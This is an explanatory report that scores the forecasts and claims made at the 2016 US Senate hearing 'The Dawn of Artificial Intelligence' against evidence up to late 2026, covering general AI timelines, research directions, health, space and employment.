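# The 2016 Senate hearing "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence": its testimony scored ten years later

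## The hearing, the witnesses and how their claims are scored

"The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" was a United States Senate hearing held on 30 November 2016. Researchers from Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University, OpenAI and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory told senators what artificial intelligence (AI) could do, where it was heading and what the government should do about it. Ten years later, many of their claims can be checked. Because the witnesses were close to the work, their testimony gives a fair idea of how much of the next decade an expert could predict.

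The hearing belonged to the Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness, part of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was its chairman. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, was the ranking member, which means the senior member from the minority party. AI was a departure for them: the previous hearing on the subcommittee's archived page, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Space, Science, and Competitiveness*, was about NASA. The official notice, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016), promised a broad overview and listed five witnesses:

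- Eric Horvitz, head of Microsoft's research lab in Redmond and interim co-chair of the Partnership on AI, a new non-profit group concerned with responsible research
- Andrew Moore, dean of the School of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon and a former Google vice president
- Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI
- Steve Chien, senior research scientist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and supervisor of its AI group
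- Andrew Futreal, professor of genomic medicine at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas

Futreal seems not to have appeared. The Computing Research Association, a body of computer science departments and laboratories, listed only the other four witnesses in its same-day account, *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*. Route Fifty, a news site for state and local officials, also counted four. Neither gave a reason, though the hearing notice had warned that the witness list might change. Nobody from a hospital was there to test the panel's large claims about health care.

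### Was it the first?

Cruz said at the hearing that it was the first congressional hearing on artificial intelligence. His press office, in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, more carefully called it the first hearing "focused solely" on the subject.

The extra word matters because the Joint Economic Committee had held a hearing on robots and automation six months earlier, on 25 May 2016. According to the transcript, *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016), Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told members about deep learning, machine learning and AI systems that beat people at games. Peters also spoke at that hearing. Cruz sat on the committee, but the transcript does not list him among the senators present. The claim therefore holds, at most, for hearings devoted to AI alone.

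Cruz added that it would not be the last, an easy prediction that soon came true. Another Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on machine learning on 12 December 2017, published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019). The number of witnesses testifying to Congress on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI).

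### AI in late 2016

The field was about sixty years old. Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, used a phrase from a 1955 proposal to define its aim as solving "the kinds of problems now reserved for humans." The boom that had caught the Senate's attention rested on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Brockman, in *Statement of Greg Brockman*, dated its start to 2012, when an academic team won the ImageNet contest with a neural network. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues at Stanford had launched ImageNet, a test of image recognition, two years earlier and had meant it to be too hard for the systems of the day. Moore (2016) credited the boom to deep learning and the sudden abundance of digital data. Horvitz added cheaper storage and a large rise in computing power.

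By the time of the hearing, deep networks were improving the recognition of speech, faces and objects. They translated conversations live in Skype and helped drivers steer Tesla's Models S and X. Most machine learning still depended on examples that people had labelled by hand. The public used AI through search engines and voice assistants, of which Cruz named Cortana, Siri, Alexa and Google Home. No chatbot could yet draft a contract or repair a program on request. OpenAI, which released ChatGPT six years to the day after the hearing, was then a small non-profit research company chaired by Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

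Shortly before the hearing, on 12 October 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, with 23 recommendations and a companion plan for federal research. The written statements by Horvitz, Moore and Brockman all raise some of the same concerns, and Moore and Brockman cite the report. It described fast progress in systems built for single tasks and little progress towards anything broader. It said that worries about super-intelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy," a line quoted in Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016).

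### Narrow and general AI

That contrast between single tasks and something broader runs through the hearing. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task. Brockman's examples were sorting images, transcribing speech and mastering a computer game. General AI, or AGI, can do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do. Definitions differ enough, though, to change a verdict.

Brockman set a fairly low bar for general systems. His written statement said they would combine "suites of different capabilities", solve many tasks and improvise when they ran into trouble. Moore wrote of a platform for a wide range of complex tasks. The White House report set a much higher bar, requiring behaviour at least as advanced as a person's "across the full range of cognitive tasks." *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit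 that studies the risks of advanced AI, reproduces that definition. The White House report also described a consensus among private-sector experts that such a system was at least decades away.

A current AI model can write software, read images and prove theorems, so it easily meets Brockman's definition of general AI. People dispute whether it meets the White House's definition, since "the full range" could include any task at which the model still does worse than a person. A forecast of general AI can therefore come true under one definition and remain open under another. This affects even a range as wide as the one Brockman gave aloud, "ten to a hundred years away", which comes from The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016).

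### The record

The Government Publishing Office printed the transcript as the Senate Commerce Committee's *The dawn of artificial intelligence* (2017). The scoring relies mainly on the written statements of Horvitz, Moore and Brockman and on the text of Cruz's opening remarks. Oral answers and all of Chien's remarks come from press reports of the time, which are weaker evidence because a reporter keeps one sentence from a long answer and sometimes changes it. The official notice put Horvitz's Partnership on AI title first, but he told the senators that he was speaking for Microsoft.

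### Sorting the claims

The testimony mixes four kinds of statement, often within a paragraph.

A description is a claim about the world in 2016, so only the facts of 2016 can show it wrong. Moore, for example, put the world's digital data at nearly 1.3 zettabytes, or 1.3 trillion gigabytes. His endnote cites a newspaper article about internet traffic, which is the amount of data that moves over networks in a year, not the amount that exists. That looks like a mistake.

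A forecast is a claim about what would happen after the hearing. Some forecasts are worded as descriptions of the present. Brockman wrote that "we're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones", but whether that was true depended almost wholly on the years to come. Other forecasts make weak claims. Horvitz wrote that AI systems for catching hospital errors "could save tens of thousands of patients per year." He gave no date or probability, and the sentence might still be true even if no hospital had ever installed such a system. Moore reported that a Carnegie Mellon team hoped one day to build accurate holograms of people from recordings of their voices. He was describing a hope rather than making a prediction, so it would be unfair to mark it as a miss.

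Cited forecasts are predictions that a speaker took from someone else. The most popular came from Accenture, a consultancy whose analysts thought AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035. Cruz and Brockman both repeated it. Moore drew on the same work more cautiously, attributing to "some economists" a gain of perhaps 2 percentage points of growth a year. Horvitz used a McKinsey estimate that advanced digital capabilities could add $2.2 trillion to US output by 2025. When such a forecast fails, the people who made it are primarily responsible for the error, but the speaker is responsible for choosing it and for repeating it accurately.

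Recommendations can't be true or false, so we can only check whether anyone followed them and what came of them. Moore, for example, suggested multi-year "star grants" to keep the top 100 researchers in universities, and Brockman wanted the government to run or support more public contests. The results of such advice are usually harder to establish than whether anyone followed it, because so much else happened to American AI in the same ten years.

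A forecast, whether the speaker's own or borrowed, gets one of five verdicts, on the evidence up to December 2026:

- Borne out: it happened, and by the speaker's date if there was one.
- Partly borne out: one distinct part came true and another did not, or the answer turns on which reasonable definition one picks.
- Not borne out: the date passed without it, or events went the other way.
- Not yet due: the date is still ahead, as with Accenture's 2035.
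- Too vague to score: two fair-minded people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it came true.

This report scores every checkable claim, including the dull ones. Reporters kept the vivid moments, such as Cruz asking when Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, would go online, and a score based on those would mostly measure who was most quotable. Scoring every claim also means including easy forecasts that hardly anyone would have bet against, such as Moore's closing expectation that AI applications would "begin to accelerate rapidly across a host of industries." That forecast gets credit, but a correct forecast of something most people doubted is worth more than several like it.

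### A worked example: Forrester's investment forecast

Cruz told the subcommittee that the market research firm Forrester had predicted AI investment would rise by more than 300 percent in 2017, to more than four times the 2016 total. This is a good case to start with because it has a number, a year and a named forecaster.

The press garbled this forecast. BigDATAwire's *AI Platforms Seen Emerging in 2017* (2016), published a month before the hearing, reported that Forrester expected AI spending to triple, a rise of 200 percent. Futurism's *The Dawn of AI* (2016), an account of the hearing itself, changed the deadline from 2017 to "the next few years." This report therefore scores the version in Cruz's own text.

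Settling this requires figures for both years from a single source that counted the same things each time. Four such counts exist. The broadest, in the economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, covers mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment and public offerings. The other three cover venture capital or start-up funding. PwC and CB Insights produced one, which appears in BigDATAwire's *VC Firms Invest Heavily in AI, Pushing Hype Bubble Bigger* (2018). KPMG produced another, which Xie (2018) reported in *Venture capital investment in AI doubled to US$12 billion in 2017*. The third is a separate CB Insights figure in MIT Technology Review's *China's AI startups scored more funding than America's last year* (2018).

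| Count | 2016 | 2017 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC and CB Insights, in BigDATAwire | $3.9 billion | $5 billion | 28% |
| Stanford HAI | $33.8 billion | $53.7 billion | 59% |
| KPMG, in Xie | about $6 billion | $12 billion | 100% |
| CB Insights, in MIT Technology Review | about $6.3 billion | $15.2 billion | 141% |

The counts disagree badly about how much money there was, but even the highest rise is less than half of what Cruz cited.

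Spending missing from the counts seems unlikely to explain why they fall short of Forrester's forecast. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), which republishes the Stanford series, leaves out companies' internal research, their capital spending and all publicly traded firms. That is a serious gap, given how much AI research Google, Facebook and Microsoft were doing in-house. But if the counted part grew by 59 percent, the uncounted part would have had to grow by well over 300 percent in a single year for the total to match Forrester's figure, which is hard to believe of large research budgets.

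The second is that Forrester may have meant something smaller, the money that businesses spend on AI products. In an undated post, one of the firm's analysts put spending on AI technologies at "probably less than a billion dollars for 2017." A fourfold rise would then need a 2016 total below $250 million, which can't be ruled out because the analyst gave no figure for 2016. In *Predictions 2018*, Forrester reviewed its 2017 predictions and declared that AI had set off the change it expected, but its evidence was a survey showing that the share of respondents whose firms were investing in AI had risen from 40 to 51 percent.

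The forecast, as Cruz stated it, did not come true. Investment rose in 2017, but in the Stanford series it did not pass four times its 2016 level until 2020, three years later than forecast.

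## What AI could do, and when general AI would come

Greg Brockman told the senators that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", as The Register reported. Counted from the day of the hearing, that range began on 30 November 2026 and ends in 2116. The forecast would be wrong if general AI arrived before the range began or still did not exist in 2116, and only the first can be checked now.

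Brockman's range spanned ninety years, but it committed him to the claim that general AI would take at least ten, which was an ordinary opinion in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when "high-level machine intelligence" would come. The survey defined this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, the researchers gave it a 10 percent chance within 9 years, about a year before Brockman's range began, and a 50 percent chance within 45.

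Respondents disagreed a lot about the date. Those from Asia expected such machines in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. The wording of the question mattered even more. When Grace and colleagues asked about the full automation of labour instead, the date given a 50 percent chance moved from 45 years away to 122. That is odd, because machines that did every task better and more cheaply would presumably take over most jobs fairly soon.

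Other polls of the period also put the date far off. In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent gave general AI an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050. Their sample leaned towards enthusiasts. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on general AI, and only 29 were leading AI experts. The same paper describes a poll sent to 193 Fellows of the field's main American society, which asked about superintelligence, a more advanced level than general AI. Of those who replied, none chose "in the next 10 years" and a quarter chose "never".

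Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy held one of the less cautious views. He wrote in May 2016, in *Some background on Open Philanthropy's views*, that there was at least a 10 percent chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

### Altman's version of the remark

In May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the forecast in his testimony for another Senate hearing chaired by Cruz. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) recalled Brockman testifying that AGI models were "probably between 10 and 100 years away."

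The Register gave the same range but wrote that general AI "could be" that far off, where Altman said "probably". The words "could be" are outside the article's quotation marks, so they may be the reporter's. Saying that something could happen within a given window leaves almost nothing to score, because it could also happen outside that window. "Probably" makes the range a claim that can fail, so the scoring here uses Altman's stronger version.

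Altman's recollection appears only in his written statement. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows that he departed from it in his spoken opening to talk about growing up with a computer in St. Louis. The written statement also said that OpenAI was now confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. Over eight and a half years, the company's window for reaching AGI had narrowed from ninety years to less than four.

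### Had general AI already arrived?

Brockman's recent remarks suggest that general AI has arrived. On 3 September 2026, at a press briefing for the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces the remark from a report in The New Stack. He made the same claim in an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 covered in *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026). Taken at face value, these remarks mean that his 2016 range was wrong by at least 88 days.

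Brockman's statement probably shouldn't be taken at face value, because he was launching a product. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept." Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

A better test is the definition of AGI that Brockman gave Congress in June 2018, when he had nothing to launch. *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, delivered to two House subcommittees, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and gives starting companies, making business deals and writing books as examples of such work.

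Current models are far beyond anything the 2016 witnesses could have shown the Senate. In a review of recent forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reports that models reached 94 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by September 2026. By October, AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. By April, models could complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with an 80 percent success rate.

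But mathematics and software are a small part of what people are paid to do. Todd estimates that 5.7 percent of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of 2025, and finds no large effect yet on employment or economic output. Those figures measure use, which can lag well behind ability, so they don't settle the question on their own. The bigger obstacle is physical work, since much economically valuable work happens in kitchens, in hospitals and on building sites. Even Altman, an optimist, expected robots to start handling routine physical tasks only in 2027. On the 2018 definition, then, general AI had probably not arrived when the range opened.

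| Definition | Had it arrived by 30 November 2026? | Verdict on "ten to a hundred years" |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman, written statement, 2016: solves many tasks and improvises | Yes | Not borne out: it came too soon |
| Altman, 2025: complex problems, at human level, in many fields | Yes | Not borne out: it came too soon |
| Brockman, House testimony, 2018: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Probably not | Not yet due |
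| White House, 2016: matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks | Disputed | Not borne out or not yet due |
| Grace and colleagues, 2017: every task, better and more cheaply | No | Not yet due |

The 2018 definition seems the fairest one for judging Brockman's forecast. His written statement in 2016 described the move to general systems as already under way, so when he said general AI was at least ten years off, he must have meant something more demanding. By the 2018 definition, the verdict is *not yet due*. If he meant only a system that can do many different things, the forecast was wrong, because such systems were in wide use years before the start of his forecast range.

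### From narrow systems to general ones

Brockman's written claim that this move was under way proved correct, and it was a much better forecast than his range. In 2016 a program that labelled photographs could not also translate a contract, but one model can now do both and write software.

Eighteen months after the Senate hearing, Brockman explained to the House why this was happening. To solve harder problems, engineers had to let the machine learn more for itself instead of supplying knowledge by hand, and a method that learns can be applied to other problems. The same kind of neural network that learned to recognise images could also learn to recognise speech. Computing power made this practical. The amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months for six years, a rise of about 300,000 times.

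Brockman told the senators that AI was at "vacuum-tube level", according to CRA. If he meant only that the field was young, he was right, though few would have disagreed. As a comparison with the history of electronics, the remark is *too vague to score*. Engineers got from vacuum tubes to modern computers by replacing the tube with the transistor and then learning to put many transistors on one chip. AI researchers kept the artificial neural network, which Brockman traced to the 1980s, but made it vastly larger and changed how its parts connect. The result could be called either a new component or the old one scaled up.

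In his best-known line, Andrew Moore called the AI systems of the day "idiot savants". He explained, as quoted by The Register, that they could only "search the space we prescribe really well." Horvitz said that the technology of the time came nowhere near Skynet (Route Fifty, 2016). Both were fair descriptions of AI in 2016, and neither man was forecasting that it would stay so limited.

Moore (2016) took the opposite view in writing. His *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* said that deep learning created the potential to advance beyond narrow AI to a general platform for "a wide range of complex tasks". The word "potential" is cautious, but he named a specific method, and that method worked. His forecast came true by his own definition of general AI. He also wrote that AI systems "may always have limitations", a claim that no evidence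 could contradict.

### Horvitz's research directions

Eric Horvitz listed seven research directions, and two of them became central to the systems people use today.

One was unsupervised learning. Horvitz saw "deep interest and opportunity ahead" in methods that could do without hand-labelled examples, and he was right about the direction. Language models begin their training in roughly this way. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text and is adjusted when it is wrong. The text contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. Later stages of training do use human judgement, but most of what a model learns comes from the first stage.

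The reason Horvitz gave fits less well with what happened. He pointed to toddlers, who learn about the world with little explicit teaching, and hoped that machines might one day learn as efficiently. Language models learned without labels, but unlike toddlers, they did so by training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

The other was what he called integrative intelligence, the joining of separate abilities such as vision and language. His example was software that wrote captions for pictures, which researchers had built by 2015. Leading models now take in pictures and text together and can answer questions about a chart or a photograph, so he was right about this direction as well. Horvitz also wrote, in one short paragraph, that training large neural networks would need new hardware and systems on the scale of a data centre. By 2025 Altman was describing a $500 billion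 project to build such infrastructure.

The list had seven directions, so some were likely to do well. Another, teaching machines to discover causes rather than just associations, has contributed much less to the systems now in use.

### Nobody described a language model

Horvitz, Moore and Brockman all mentioned language in their written statements. Brockman listed "language understanding" with robotics and personal assistants as areas that needed better contests. Horvitz treated it as one ability among several. None of them suggested that a program trained to predict text might write essays, answer medical questions and fix software, and that this would be the route to more general systems.

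Moore came closest to describing the result, but he expected a different way of reaching it. He backed a proposal called the Open Knowledge Network, or TOkeN, which would hold "every known concept from the world of science, business, medicine, and human affairs" in machine-readable form. He expected it to speed up applications from diagnosing disease to designing products. Moore was right that AI needed broad knowledge of the world, but he thought governments, universities and companies would have to organise that knowledge first. Language models learned much of it from ordinary text that nobody had organised for them.

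No one at the hearing said that language models would not come, so it would be harsh to call this a failed forecast. Even the makers of language models were slow to see their importance. When Brockman spoke to the House in June 2018, OpenAI had just released a language model trained on books. He mentioned it in a parenthesis and gave a full paragraph to a system that played the video game Dota.

### Cars and hospitals

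Horvitz's main examples of what AI could do for the public were transport and health care. He gave large numbers for both, but no dates.

Horvitz wrote that driver-assistance systems "show promise for saving hundreds of thousands of lives worldwide", at a time when road accidents killed about 1.2 million people a year. He did not say over how many years, or in how many cars, but his American figures allow a rough check on whether the idea was sensible. He put US road deaths at over 30,000 a year and reported that nearly 20 percent of accidents were failures to stop. He also cited an estimate that warning and automatic braking systems could cut serious injuries in rear-end collisions by nearly half. If failures to stop also caused a fifth of the deaths, and braking systems in every car halved that number, they would save about 3,000 lives a year. Assuming a fifth is generous, because rear-end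 collisions are rarely the deadliest kind. Other systems, such as those that keep a car from leaving the road, would have to save many more lives to reach the "many thousands" he mentioned.

He also wrote that automated cars "promise to enhance" both traffic flow and safety. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but he gave no amount or date for the improvements, so the claim is *too vague to score*, as is the claim about driver assistance.

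The hospital claims also lack an agreed baseline, so a hospital system could hardly tell whether AI had fulfilled them. Horvitz cited three estimates of how many Americans died each year from preventable hospital errors: nearly 100,000, more than 250,000 and more than 400,000. If AI prevented 20,000 of these deaths, the low end of his "tens of thousands", that would be about a fifth of the lowest estimate but at most a twentieth of the highest.

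Horvitz was more precise about the problem of readmissions. About 20 percent of the Medicare patients in one study were back in hospital within 30 days, at an estimated cost of $17.4 billion in 2004. He cited research, including his own, showing that a model trained on hospital records could identify the patients most likely to return. Identifying them prevents readmissions only if the hospital then gives them help that works. Horvitz said that such models "could be used" to decide who got extra help but did not forecast how many readmissions this would prevent, so these claims are also *too vague to score*.

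### Spacecraft

Steve Chien had an easier task because his main example had been working for years. Chien (2017), in *The Expanding Reach of Artificial Intelligence in Space Exploration*, said AI reached space in 2004, when software began to operate Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite. The software ran the satellite for over a dozen years, acquiring more than 60,000 images and issuing nearly 3 million commands.

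The software studied volcanoes, floods and fires from orbit, according to I-Connect007's *How do you get a robot to recognize a surprise?*, a reprint of a JPL press release. The release also describes two AI programs on Mars: WATCH, which captured images of dust devils from the Opportunity rover, and its successor, AEGIS, which chooses targets for the Curiosity rover's laser. Signals take minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so a rover that can choose for itself gets more done in a day. Chien hoped a future spacecraft passing an icy moon might detect an erupting plume and change its plans to study it.

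In JPL's copy of the release, *A.I. Will Prepare Robots for the Unknown*, Chien and his colleague Kiri Wagstaff stressed that AI in space still had a long way to go. Wagstaff expected people to keep giving high-level direction for the foreseeable future.

Chien told the hearing that exploring the "nooks and crannies of the Solar System" would need AI but had "no clear financial motive", The Register reported. He was describing the situation at the time, as part of a case for public funding. He was right about the outer planets, and no paying customer for exploring them has appeared since. The claim would be wrong if he had meant all of space, since companies were already selling satellite images and communications in 2016.

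### How other forecasters did

Experts with far more evidence than the 2016 panel have also misjudged the pace of AI. Todd compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated it. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

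Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which a mathematics institute offered a million dollars each. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Todd had also predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, about a third of what they reached.

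Some forecasts instead expected progress too soon. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace they had described, and later raised their estimate to about 75 percent. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and output so soon.

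The Senate witnesses can't be ranked against these people, because they gave almost no numerical forecasts of what AI would be able to do. The closest is the ten years at the start of Brockman's range. Ten years was not too long if general AI means what he told the House in 2018. If it means what he wrote for the Senate in 2016, ten years was too long, the same mistake most of the experts in Todd's review made.

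## Jobs, the supply of AI experts and the lead over China

Many economic figures came up at the hearing, nearly all taken from other sources. The witnesses' own claims about jobs were vaguer. Horvitz wrote that AI would "likely have significant influences on jobs and the economy" and that the country had an "urgent need" to train and retrain its workers. He did not say how many jobs, which ones or by when. People could reach opposite conclusions about this forecast depending on whether they looked at the unemployment rate in 2026 or the hiring of young office workers, so it is *too vague to score*.

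Moore was more hopeful. *U.S. Needs To Train More AI Experts To Stave Off Global Competitors* (Spice, 2016), Carnegie Mellon's own account of the day, quotes him encouraging technologies "that help us accomplish more in our jobs rather than eliminating those jobs." Besides expressing that wish, he forecast in his written statement that AI working "in close synergy with humans" would be a dominant pattern of its use.

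### Employment ten years on

The American labour market shows no mass displacement so far. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, lower than in the month of the hearing. That rate makes the market look stronger than it is, because it doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work, and the labour force had shrunk by 1 million in a year, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Employers also cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Payrolls had still grown over the year to October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* (2026).

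Economists at Goldman Sachs tried to directly count the jobs lost to AI. They found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with some 1.6 million layoffs a month for all reasons.

The count could be too low, since it leaves out hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when people leave. It could also be too high, since it relies on companies' stated reasons for layoffs, and a firm that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI. Using its own model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June, roughly twice the rate of announced layoffs. But construction work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

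In its outlook for 2027, Goldman predicts about one more year of low hiring and low firing before AI starts to displace more people, as reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Its economists say that routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, disappeared in steps during past recessions and did not come back. If AI follows that pattern, healthy employment figures in 2026 are weak evidence of how workers will fare in the next downturn.

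### Young workers

The clearest sign of harm so far is among people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from the payroll company ADP. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take over.

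Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the study found no sign of economy-wide job losses.

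The declines came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more. They were concentrated in occupations where people used AI mainly to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people used it mainly to support their own work. Moore's forecast of close synergy is therefore *partly borne out*, since it describes many jobs well but not the ones that beginners in exposed occupations used to get.

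Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap narrows when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in the ADP records. A common rival explanation is that high interest rates stopped technology firms from hiring. This explanation looks less convincing than it did in 2025, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when the researchers exclude technology firms.

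*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no statistically significant rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. The paper used the government's monthly household survey and compared those months with the same months in the four previous years, because graduate unemployment rises every summer. It also found no statistically significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the result.

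Both findings can be right. If a graduate can't get a programming job and takes one in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower but unemployment is no higher. The household survey is also much smaller than the payroll records, so it could miss a modest effect.

Horvitz did name young people among those who might face an uncertain future, but he expected the cause to be a lack of technical skills. The young workers in the payroll study lost ground in jobs built on codified knowledge, the kind that formal education teaches best. More science and technology degrees, which he recommended, might not have protected them.

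### Senator Nelson's truck drivers

Senator Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, was worried about truck drivers. "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?" he asked, as quoted by Riley in *Congress Wonders What'll Happen When the Robots Take Our Jobs*. Nelson had in mind an interview in which Elon Musk described self-driving trucks, and he added that "maybe truck drivers don't want to be trained to work on a computer." Riley wrote that 1.7 million Americans had trucking jobs.

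The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* counts 2,235,100 such drivers in 2024 and projects 4 percent more by 2034. Trucking companies, whose payrolls include office staff but not the drivers employed by shops and factories, had 1,520,900 workers in June 2025, almost exactly as many as a year before, according to FreightWaves' *Truck transportation jobs* (2025). Nelson asked a question and made no forecast, so his remark can't be scored as right or wrong. But AI threatened the jobs of people who work on computers before those of truck drivers, so retraining drivers for computer work looks like worse advice than it did in 2016.

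Riley's article also says automation would replace at least five million American jobs by 2020. No witness said this. The number resembles a World Economic Forum estimate from January 2016, which covered 15 large economies rather than the United States alone.

### The borrowed forecasts

Four more of the cited forecasts have reached their dates. Accenture's has not.

| Cited forecast | Cited by | Due | Verdict |
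|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester: AI eliminates 6% of jobs in five years | Moore | 2021 | Not borne out |
| Almost 20% more computer and information analyst jobs | Horvitz | 2024 | Not borne out |
| McKinsey: digital capabilities could add $2.2 trillion to US GDP | Horvitz | 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Up to 2 million manufacturing jobs could go unfilled | Horvitz | 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Accenture: AI could double annual growth rates | Cruz, Brockman | 2035 | Not yet due |

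Moore cited Forrester only in an endnote, to support the remark that some economists feared for middle-income jobs. Six percent of American jobs in 2016 was nearly 9 million. At the end of 2021 the country had more jobs than in 2016, even after the pandemic. New jobs can offset the loss of old ones, so that alone doesn't refute Forrester. But Goldman's total count of AI layoffs is about a fortieth of 9 million, even though it starts after Forrester's deadline and covers far more capable systems.

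Horvitz's estimate for analysts seems to come from federal projections, which put systems analysts and information security analysts in one group. By official counts, that group grew 8 percent, from about 651,000 people in 2014 to 704,000 in 2024. The number of security analysts more than doubled, while the number of systems analysts, a much larger occupation, fell. AI's part in either change cannot be isolated.

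The same difficulty rules out scoring the McKinsey figure. It covered "advanced digital capabilities" in general, of which AI was one part, and nobody can observe what American output would have been without them. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman reports that yearly investment in AI hardware was $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1 percent of GDP. But that is spending on building AI, whereas McKinsey was estimating what the economy would gain from using digital technology.

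The consultancy Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute published the manufacturing estimate in 2015. If it meant 2 million vacancies at one time, it was far too high, since openings in manufacturing peaked at roughly a million in 2022. It could also have meant all the jobs that went unfilled at some point over ten years, but there is no agreed way to count those. Because the estimate was worded with "as many as" and "could", almost any result would be consistent with it.

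Accenture's forecast has nine years left, and growth shows no sign of doubling yet. Goldman expects the American economy to grow by 2.4 percent in 2027, which it calls above the consensus. World growth averaged 2.9 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, slightly less than the 3.2 percent of the 2010s, according to World Bank figures that Lichtenberg quotes from the political writer Richard Hanania. Cruz also cited Accenture's claim that AI could raise labour productivity by up to 40 percent by the same date, so that claim is *not yet due* either.

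### Moore's million students

When senators asked about too few jobs, Moore told them that the shortage of trained workers kept him up at night. He said the country needed to prepare a million high-school students for the AI industry. CRA and Spice agree on the age group, but Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* gives it as middle school. The Engadget article also includes his reasoning: perhaps 1 percent of the million would stay with the subject, and even if 400 of them became experts at the level of the witnesses, there would still be too much work for them.

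The country followed part of this advice. American students have since taken well over a million Advanced Placement exams in computer science, but those courses mostly teach programming and general computing. Teaching AI in schools did not become a stated federal aim until an executive order in April 2025.

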